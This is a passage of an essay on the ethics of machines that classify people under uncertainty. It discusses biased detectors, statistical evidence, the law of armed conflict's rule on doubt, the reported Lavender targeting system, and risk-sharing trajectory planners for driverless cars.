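An accuracy of 99% does not show which people the machine gets wrong. Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 use wheelchairs, and two detectors each miss 1,000 people. The first misses people at random. The second was trained on people who walk, and it misses half of the wheelchair users and nobody else.

| | Random misses | Misses in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users missed (of 2,000) | About 20 | 1,000 |
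| Other people missed (of 98,000) | About 980 | 0 |
| Share of people detected | 99% | 99% |
| A wheelchair user's chance of being missed | 1% | 50% |

Wheelchair users can object that the second detector's working definition of a person leaves many of them out, a complaint nobody has about the first. They can also object that they alone bear the risk that comes with keeping everyone else safe. Neither objection shows up in a count of deaths, which is the same for both detectors.

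The misses may be even more concentrated than the table suggests. If errors are random, everyone who crosses in front of 100 such cars has the same 63% chance that at least one will fail to detect them. If the second detector fails on particular wheelchair designs, it misses the same 1,000 people every time they cross and always detects the other 1,000.

Systematic errors are often easier to correct than random ones, which makes it worse to leave them uncorrected. Engineers may not know how to remove a random 1% error rate, but once they know that the detector misses wheelchair users, they can collect more pictures of them. The misses are an oversight until someone checks, but a company that learns of them and keeps selling the detector has decided to accept the risk for that group. To find such errors, the company has to measure each group separately, and a small test will include few members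 of a group that makes up 2% of the population. A random sample of 500 people would include about ten wheelchair users.

Equal error rates are not enough either, because a company could achieve them by making its detector miss half the people in each group, which would help no one. The complaint is strongest when the company could have reduced the group's risk without making others much worse off.

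### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

A machine can also wrong someone by judging him on what is usual for people like him. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this for decades as the problem of statistical evidence. In a standard example, which goes back to the American legal scholar Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no one can tell from the film which man stood aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think a court may not convict him on that alone. They would accept the word of a witness who recognised him, even if such witnesses are right only 95% of the time.

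Thomson, who devised the footbridge case, tried to explain the difference in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She asks for evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. The witness's testimony has that connection because his hitting the guard caused her to say she saw him do it. The figure of 99 in 100 describes the yard as a whole, and nothing this man did explains why the court is applying it to him in particular.

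In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss explains the difference in terms of knowledge. On her account, a court needs to know that the defendant is guilty, or at least to have a kind of knowledge about how likely his guilt is. Someone who has only the statistic ought to keep in mind that the defendant may be the exception. Because the evidence does not rule that out, they do not know that he is guilty.

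David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), they call the witness's evidence sensitive because she would probably not have accused the man if he had stood aside. The statistic would have been almost the same even then. They think this difference matters because of incentives. If courts convicted on the statistic, a prisoner would gain almost nothing by staying out of the attack, since he would be convicted either way.

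Other critics deny that statistical evidence is deeply different from evidence about an individual. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations. A witness's testimony counts as evidence only because people with good eyesight, in good light, are usually right. Courts also convict on DNA matches, which are strong evidence because few people share a profile. Thomson could reply that DNA evidence has the causal connection she requires, because the culprit left the DNA at the scene. But anyone who excludes good statistical evidence must expect more mistakes, some of which will harm people.

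A camera image passes Thomson's test because light from this particular body produced the pixels. But the case probability also depends on the base rate. On the motorway described earlier, people are so rare that a flagged shape has only a 9% chance of being a person. If a woman were standing there beside her broken-down car, the machine would count her as 0.09 of a death because other people are rarely there.

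Ignoring the base rate would be worse than using it, even though using it sounds unjust. Suppose the car must hit either a flagged shape, which would die if it is a person, or a cyclist, who would have a 60% chance of dying. Over a thousand such choices, hitting the shape kills about 90 people and hitting the cyclist kills about 600. A car that used the school-gates base rate on the motorway would put the probability that the shape is a person at 99% and hit the cyclist every time. The woman by her car has no guarantee of being spared, but she is not being accused of anything, and nobody is using her death to punish or deter.

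The objection is much stronger when the category is "fighter". Classifying a man as a fighter implies that he has given up his protection from attack by what he does, which is close to a verdict. If a machine bases that verdict on his age, his district and the people he telephones, he cannot make himself safe by refusing to fight. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's point about incentives then applies to a whole population, even if the machine is right 99% of the time.

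### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict has a rule about uncertain victims. Armies may attack enemy combatants, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough for this rule to apply.

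Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, trace the wording of the rule on persons in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly so that soldiers would understand the rule. Article 52(3), which covers buildings such as houses, schools and places of worship, does use "presumed". Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule on persons was never a presumption of the kind courts use, which carries a burden of proof. As they read it, the drafters wanted to stop soldiers from shooting people before checking whether they were civilians.

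States that have accepted the protocol interpret "doubt" in different ways. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and the Danish and Australian manuals refer to giving people the benefit of the doubt. Huemer distinguishes different ways of applying a constraint, and these readings resemble them. If any doubt at all protected a person, an army could almost never attack. Britain's version works like a risk threshold without a number, and Norway's comes close to weighing expected harms.

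If a man on a roof had a 20% chance of being a civilian and "substantial" meant 30%, the British version would not protect him. Under the Norwegian version, his protection would depend partly on whether soldiers below were likely to die if they held their fire. A man who may be a sniper aiming at them would be in more danger than a man who may be carrying a message, even if the doubt about both were the same.

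The United States has not ratified the protocol. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined, contained any such presumption, and argued that one might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an American journal of international law. But commanders who act in good faith and take feasible precautions may still attack "even if they have some doubt".

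Good faith here means an honest belief that the target is a military objective. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage. Speculation is not enough. For example, being a male of military age does not by itself make someone a target, and the manual makes no exception for places where most such men are fighters.

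In *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, thinks the change may endanger both civilians and warfighters. Nasu and Watts object that the manual applies the presumption to everyone, while the protocol applies its rule only in cases of doubt. They also consider the rule's status in customary law unsettled. A former legal adviser, in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, objects that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume a target is a civilian but cannot tell them how certain commanders must be to overcome that presumption.

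A human commander can apply a standard that doesn't specify a number, but an engineer programming a cut-off has to choose one. A system's score is also not an honest belief. A commander might honestly believe that the system is right about 90% of the people it names, but that is a belief about the list as a whole. Whether it amounts to believing that a particular man on the list is a fighter is the same question the prison-yard problem raises.

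### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported a case of this kind, involving a system called Lavender. Their report, copied in the AI Incident Database, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nover, citing the Guardian's coverage in *Israel's lethal AI*, writes that the system marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

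The report also describes a book in which the commander of Israeli intelligence unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The book's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. These features reflect a person's own behavior, so they are better evidence of being a fighter than age or sex. They are still weak evidence, since relatives share groups with militants and people in a war lose phones.

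According to the officers, intelligence staff tested Lavender by manually checking a random sample of several hundred of its names. They judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and about two weeks into the war the army approved its widespread use. If the same 10% error rate applied to a list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of the number killed.

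The 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, which is different from the system's overall accuracy. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so the same system could be described as wrongly marking 3,700 of them, or fewer than one in 500. Both descriptions would be correct, but for someone already on the list, the chance of having been marked wrongly is 10%.

The 10% error rate is uncertain even as a share of the list. If checkers found 30 errors in a sample of 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 13%, assuming the checkers made no mistakes. An officer told +972 that the numbers kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition included police and civil defence workers. Others described the system wrongly flagging people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who had been given a militant's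 old phone. The 10% is also an average. If half the names had a 2% chance of being wrong and the other half 18%, the overall error rate would still be 10%, but someone who accepts a 10% risk threshold would have to protect half the people on the list.

The test may also have measured the wrong thing, because a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Hamas also ran a civil administration. If some of the people correctly linked to it had no part in the fighting, the share of mistakes under the law of armed conflict was higher than 10%.

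Human review could in principle have caught many of these errors. But the officers said reviews were often a rubber stamp lasting as little as 20 seconds, according to an opinion column on the investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said they used the time mainly to check that the target was a man, which would catch women marked by mistake but not men. They also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant, so even an attack on a correctly identified target could kill many civilians.

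The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Nover notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists, so the disagreement is mostly about what people did with the output.

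There is little outside evidence. The Conversation points out that the Guardian's article used the same six sources, so it is not independent confirmation. No independent test of the system's error rate appears to have become public since. The officers' accounts agree in enough detail to be taken seriously, but the 10% figure still comes from anonymous insiders, who attributed it to the army's own check.

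If the officers are right, Lavender lacked almost all the safeguards that make courts tolerable. The standard of proof was below Blackstone's 91%, the review was too short to find a mistake, and the people at risk could not learn of the accusation or answer it.

### Autonomous weapons and human review in 2026

Even on the officers' account, Lavender would not have been an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines such weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system that only recommends names falls outside the definition, even if a person takes only 20 seconds to approve each one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that people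 still disagree about what the term covers, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human initiative. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised document says that humans currently initiate actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but supplies none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

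The two statements are compatible, since the new chapter is about the future. But the change from initiating to monitoring matters for doubtful cases. A human who is unsure, distracted or too slow will not start an attack, but she will also fail to stop one that the machine has started. Monitoring therefore reverses the default that Article 50(1) sets for doubt. The operator in Tempe was also monitoring a machine that would continue unless she intervened.

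Monitoring also depends on institutions that investigate strikes afterwards, because without investigations an army cannot know its error rate, however good its software is. In the United States these institutions have become weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams intended to limit civilian harm. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report, which says that the department's civilian protection centre has lost most of its employees, given up a database of records, and been building an AI assistant to get through its work faster. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation when a group of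 Western governments that it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians.

As of early October 2026, states have not agreed a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on those that target people in 2021, and in 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general urged states to agree a treaty by 2026. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members are due to hold a review conference in November. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. Until a treaty is agreed, the ordinary law of armed conflict applies to these weapons as it does to others. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, in which experts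 try to set out what that law requires of military AI, was still the subject of workshops in spring 2026.

### When each side would accept an imperfect definition

Someone who minimises expected harm can accept a definition that is wrong 1% or even 10% of the time if acting on it does less expected harm than any available alternative, including a slower decision or no machine. To check this, the designers have to measure errors where the machine will work, weight killing by k, and count the extra decisions the machine makes possible. According to the officers, the army did measure Lavender's errors on a sample of the names it selected, but a 90% success rate does not show whether the attacks did less harm than the alternatives.

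A believer in constraints will require the chance that each particular person is innocent to be below t, so a low average for the whole list cannot satisfy her. She also has to apply the limit to each person separately, because a limit on the total risk would force the courts to close after a thousand trials. But a limit for each person does not rule out Huemer's example of the randomly chosen city, so she needs another rule against plans that are sure to kill many innocent people.

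People who follow Thomson or Moss care about where the evidence comes from. They could accept a machine that is wrong 5% of the time if it judges people on what they do, and reject one that is wrong only 1% of the time because it relies on what is usual for their group. Over 100,000 decisions, the machine they prefer would make 4,000 more errors. Many people would accept those errors in a court, but it is hard to see what would justify them on a road, where the errors are deaths and nobody is accused of anything.

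Opponents of autonomous weapons would reject any definition of "fighter" as a machine's sole ground for killing, but most of them could welcome an imperfect definition of "person" that makes a machine hold its fire. A weapon that mistakes a statue for a person only loses a target, and a car that brakes for a poster only annoys the driver behind. They would still want the definition to work equally well for people in wheelchairs and people lying on the ground, since anyone it misses loses the protection. Their position is workable as long as holding back is safe. It fails at the lever, because the label "person" that protects the five people on the main track is also the reason for sending the trolley at the workman.

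## Dividing risk among road users

A driverless car decides how much danger each person near it faces, even if it never faces anything like Thomson's switch. Whenever it chooses how much room to give a cyclist or how closely to follow a van, it lowers the risk for some people and raises it for others. Goodall argues that these small choices matter because software repeats them. A slight imbalance in risk means little on one trip, but over a whole fleet it changes how many people crash.

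Goodall's main example comes from a 2014 patent. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Hitting the small car would probably do less damage overall, so a car that minimises expected harm moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this. He thinks the behaviour may be legal but seems unfair, although people might accept it if the company explained and justified the rule. A car might also leave more room behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. Small, cheap cars would then have more crashes, and if poorer people mostly own them, the rule would unintentionally discriminate against the poor.

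Another patent, which Google received in 2015, puts numbers on such trade-offs. In its example, a car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and moving to the left lane would give it a better view. Each bad event gets a penalty, which is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1, and the two risks count equally. These figures are only illustrations, as Goodall points out, but any real system would need figures like them.

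### A planner that divides risk

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have tried to make a car divide risk fairly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes their planner, which first generates many trajectories, or paths the car could follow over the next few seconds. It then calculates how much risk each trajectory creates for each road user, picks a trajectory, and repeats the process at the next time step.

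The risk R to a person is the chance of a collision, C, multiplied by the harm it would do, H:

R = C × H.

H runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), and is based on the probability of a serious injury in American crash records. It depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change the person's speed. For a collision between road users A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change in A's speed is

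Δv = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner converts Δv into harm with the formula

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where the constants come from the crash records and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. People inside vehicles and people outside them have separate versions of this formula. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, sex and quality of life, and they do not rank death against lifelong disability.

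A trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value of C × H at any moment along it. The planner sorts trajectories into four levels, from worst to best: those the car physically cannot follow, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It always chooses from the best level that contains any. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, for example, the car stays behind her. The maximum acceptable risk resembles the risk threshold t, except that the planner can exceed it when no available trajectory stays within it. Someone who believes in constraints would not accept this exception when deciding whether to pull the lever, but a moving car has to follow some trajectory.

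Within a level, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest cost. For valid trajectories, the cost includes risk, travel time and comfort. For the others, only risk counts:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

The weights w set the importance of each term. (One version of the preprint misprints the last term as a second J_B, which would cancel out the first. Geisslinger and colleagues print J_R in another version, as their explanation requires.) For n road users, the terms are:

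- J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n, the average risk. Minimising it minimises total risk, which is the expected-harm rule with killing and letting die weighted equally.
- J_E, the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
- J_M = (the largest H)^γ, the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and reduces the influence of this term.
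- J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_nR_n, where r is a road user's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. Subtracting it makes the risks of responsible people count for less.

Responsibility can come from breaking traffic rules, from driving a heavy vehicle, or from having had more room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that weighing responsibility will discourage people who know that driverless cars will stop from stepping out in front of them. They concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

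### Where the principles disagree

Suppose the car can take either of two trajectories, and three people are nearby. Their risks are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.11 on trajectory A, and 0.06 each on trajectory B. If any collision would cause harm of 0.5 on A and 0.8 on B, their chances of being hit are 4%, 4% and 22% on A, and 7.5% each on B.

| Term | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
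| Average risk, J_B | 0.05 | 0.06 | A |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.06 | 0 | B |
| Worst harm, J_M, with γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |

If only the first two terms count and their weights are equal, the total is 0.11 for A and 0.06 for B, so the car takes B. It would take A only if average risk had more than six times the weight of inequality. Adding the worst-harm term with the same weight raises the totals to 0.61 for A and 0.86 for B, so the car takes A. If the exponent γ is 20, the worst-harm term is almost zero and the car takes B again. So whether the car endangers one person more or everyone somewhat can depend on an exponent that few members of the public would recognise as a moral choice.

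Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. They commented, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The example above supports the second criticism. Any theory with more than one value has to trade them off, so conflict alone is not a fatal flaw, but it means that much of the moral judgement lies in choosing the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that choice to a future social consensus.

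A more serious problem with the equality term is that it can favour endangering one person even when this helps nobody. Take two people with risks of 0.02 and 0.11. With equal weights on average risk and inequality, the cost is 0.065 + 0.09 = 0.155. If the safer person's risk rises to 0.11 as well, the cost falls to 0.11. With any number of people, raising the lowest risk reduces the combined cost of these two terms whenever inequality has more than half the weight of average risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, a name that goes back to Derek Parfit. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations, so the objection applies to their settings, although travel time, comfort and the worst-harm term could still lead the car to choose differently.

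A planner could avoid this by giving priority to people at high risk, for instance by adding up the squares of the risks. The total would be 0.0129 for trajectory A and 0.0108 for B, so the car would still choose B, but raising the safer person's risk from 0.02 to 0.11 would always count as a loss.

The responsibility term also needs correcting. The preprint divides the sum of the risks by n in J_B but not in J_R. If there are three people and one has a responsibility of 0.5, his risk is weighted by 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative, so the formula would reward endangering him. Geisslinger and colleagues say the shared weight w_B prevents this, which is true if J_R is also divided by n, because his risk then counts half as much as anyone else's.

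### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. The selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Under the ethical planner, the car itself faced risks similar to those under the selfish planner, while other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks.

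The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. The other road users also followed fixed scripts and did not react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The university said it had validated the algorithm only in simulations and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

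The planner calculates everyone's risk from what the car itself can observe. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that the same manoeuvre can look different to other people. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, its sensors may show plenty of room while the other driver has no idea it is coming. Their planner therefore estimates two collision risks for the car and each other road user, one based on what the car knows about the other road user and one based on what the other road user probably knows about the car. An egoistic setting minimises the first, an altruistic setting the second, and a collective setting the average of the two.

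They tested these settings in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest were merges or motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic setting, which gives no weight to the car's own passengers, did worst overall. It put the car at considerably more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

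The collective setting did not always make the car drive more cautiously. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its path, and dropped back into a wider gap when they could not. The percentages describe scores calculated by the car's software, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also did not react to the car.

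Whose evidence should count is also a moral question. If a driver's surprise might make him swerve, it adds to the danger, and a car that minimised expected harm should already allow for it. But if he would only feel uneasy for a moment, his higher estimate of the risk reflects a different and smaller harm. Averaging the two estimates treats both cases alike.

Neither planner learns from experience. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the penalty for risk is almost always close to zero, which gives the software little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore stored past moments and replayed the informative ones more often, above all those where the software's predictions of reward or risk had been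 most wrong.

The software was trained on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested on 75 new ones. Under the strictest limit on risk, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for software trained without any ethical cost and 0.165 for a version without the special replay. The car's own risk also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. It was 0.041 with a selfish version of the software, so reducing the risk to others seemed to protect the car too. Under the loosest limit, however, the selfish car's own risk was slightly lower (0.025 compared with 0.031).

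The training also relied on numbers that Li and Okhrin chose by hand. The software earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Because the last two penalties are equal, the points alone would create no incentive to leave an otherwise empty road to avoid killing somebody, so that incentive has to come from the separate limit on risk.

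### Planners that take identity for granted

None of these planners includes p, the probability that an object is a person. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that detection is uncertain but model only uncertainty about where other road users will go. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner treats only an object's position, direction and speed as uncertain. Li and Okhrin assume that a reliable perception system has already found everyone. Their software receives data on only the four nearest pedestrians and cyclists, so it would not account for any others in a crowd.

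Adding p looks easy, because a planner could multiply each risk by it:

R = p × C × H.

Multiplying risk by p works for total risk but badly distorts the equality term. Suppose three people each have a risk of 0.06. A fourth shape has a p of 0.3, and if it is a person, that person's risk is also 0.06. Multiplying by p gives the shape a risk of 0.018, so it appears safest. With equal weights on average risk and inequality, the planner can lower its cost function by driving closer to the shape until its figure reaches 0.06. If the shape is a person, that person's risk is then 0.2. A rule meant to protect people from unequal treatment would therefore most endanger those whom detectors recognise least confidently.

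A better method is to use p when calculating total risk but leave it out when comparing one person's risk with another's. The car would then compare risks as if the shape were a person. But every jacket on a post would count as a full person, and the car might endanger pedestrians to divide risk fairly between them and a jacket. Engineers would have to exclude shapes with a very low p, which brings back a threshold.

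### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The worst-harm term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. In *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben applied this rule to crashes. For each manoeuvre, his algorithm estimates every person's chance of survival and finds the lowest. It then selects the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and so on.

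If the risks in the earlier example were risks of death, the lowest chance of survival would be 89% on trajectory A and 94% on B, so Leben's algorithm would choose B. The Munich planner's worst-harm term favours A because it measures how bad a crash could be, regardless of how likely it is. Both rules are presented as based on Rawls, but they use different definitions of who is worst off.

In Thomson's switch case, Leben's algorithm pulls the lever. The lowest chance of survival is zero either way, so the algorithm compares the next-lowest, which is 100% if the five live and zero if they die. A small change in the odds can reverse this choice. If each of the five has a 1% chance of surviving the trolley, and the man on the side track would have no chance if it were diverted, the lowest chance is higher when the machine does nothing. The algorithm then leaves the trolley on course, which results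 in 4.95 expected deaths instead of one.

In a 2018 reply to Leben, Geoff Keeling objects that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a cyclist a 10% chance of survival and leaves ten bystanders unharmed, while another gives all eleven people an 11% chance. Maximin selects the second, and the expected number of deaths rises from 0.9 to about 9.8. Treating small differences as ties would not solve this, because the same problem would arise with a difference just large enough to count. Giving the worst-off extra weight, as squaring does, is less extreme than maximin because large enough losses to other people can outweigh a small gain for the worst-off.

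The economist John Harsanyi disputed maximin itself in the 1970s. He argued that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose whatever was best on average if they assumed they were equally likely to be anyone. With three people near the car, that means trajectory A. Rawls replied that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning those probabilities. His reply is harder to apply to a car, because its designers have accident statistics and can estimate how often any given person will be in each position.

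### Claims before and after the outcome

Rawls's approach is one kind of contractualism, the view that acts are right if everyone they affect could accept the principles behind them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon developed a version in which people object to principles on their own behalf. A principle fails if someone has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to the alternatives, and small objections from many people do not add up to a large one.

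Risk creates a difficulty for this view, because the strength of an objection depends on when the person makes it. Under ex ante contractualism, it depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1% risk of death supports only a weak objection. Under ex post contractualism, it depends on what actually happens to each person, so anyone who is killed has a full-strength objection, however unlikely the death was.

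Johann Frick illustrates the difference in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because about a thousand children would die with the second, and each of them would lose far more than the use of a leg. An ex ante contractualist chooses the second, because every child's prospects are better with it. Frick accepts the ex ante view, which also explains why driving is permissible. Some people will certainly die on the roads, but most people gain more from travelling than they lose from their own small risk.

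The ex ante view seems to permit too much, though. Suppose six people do not know which of them will be on the footbridge and which five will be on the track. Each would prefer a rule that allows pushing, since it cuts their risk of death from five in six to one in six. On that reasoning, the man on the bridge has no complaint when somebody pushes him. Frick answers that every stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person given what is known at that stage. Once the man is on the bridge, everyone knows that pushing him will kill him, so he can object.

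Frick's test bears on Fried's question about which moment should govern how we judge a driverless car. Engineers can justify the car's rule to the public before anyone knows who will be in the road, but under Frick's test they must also be able to justify it when the car turns towards a particular person. A rule of braking for anything that might be a person passes easily, but a rule of swerving towards a lone pedestrian to spare five may not.

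It is uncertain whether an unidentified victim has a weaker claim than a known one, but people certainly behave as though he does. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for a named child's operation but hardly notice that a tax cut will cause a few preventable deaths in hospitals. Goodall makes a similar point about the American transport department's figure of $9.4 million for preventing one death. Officials use it to compare safety improvements, but nobody thinks it settles whether to rescue trapped miners or permits someone to kill a person in exchange for paying that amount. He suggests that the value a car places on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

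Knowing a victim's name isn't in itself a reason to favour them, because a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's. The stronger argument for favouring an identified victim is that the risk to them is more concentrated. Suppose a machine can send the trolley towards one workman, who will certainly die, or into a fork where it will kill one of two workmen, each with a 50% risk. An ex ante contractualist prefers the fork, since nobody's prospects there are as bad as the lone workman's. But if the fork leads to three men and the trolley will kill two of them, each has a 67% risk, and the ex ante view still prefers the fork, even though one more person will die. Adding up squared risks also favours spreading them out. It treats one certain death as being as bad as a 1% risk for each of 10,000 people, of whom about 100 would die. Someone can reasonably give concentration some weight and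 still find that equivalence absurd.

Doubt about whether a shape is a person is different from ordinary risk. If a man has a 30% chance of being hit, he also has a 70% chance of walking away, which is partly why his ex ante objection is weaker. If a shape has a 30% chance of being a person and the car is certain to hit it, either a man will certainly die or no man is there, so nobody has a 70% chance of walking away. Multiplying the harm by 0.3 therefore reflects uncertainty about whether the man is there, not his chance of being hit. This can still be the best way to reduce deaths, but nobody could justify it to him by saying that his risk was only 30%.

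A defender of the ex ante view can reply that before anyone is on the road, each person faces a small chance that a car will one day mistake them for a jacket, and everyone gains from a rule that cars do not swerve to avoid every jacket. This is a good justification if the chance is about the same for everybody. It is weaker for children, whom research detectors missed almost twice as often as adults. Children can object before any crash occurs, because their prospects under the rule are already worse.

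### German and European rules

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published twenty rules in 2017. Under these rules, a car that cannot avoid all damage must put human life first and accept harm to animals or property to prevent injury to people. The commission held that no way of programming a car to choose between one human life and another is beyond ethical dispute. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it may not offset victims against one another. People who help create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who do not. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

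The ban on offsetting victims reflects German constitutional law. In 2006, the country's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. To reconcile the ban with reducing injuries, the commission relied on the ex ante argument that programming which lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those who later die because of it. The commission admitted that it had not fully agreed on this point. The Munich planner's average-risk term is easy to defend this way when people's positions are unknown. But when the car has three particular people in front of it and picks a trajectory because it is safer for two of them, the choice looks more like the offsetting that the commission prohibited.

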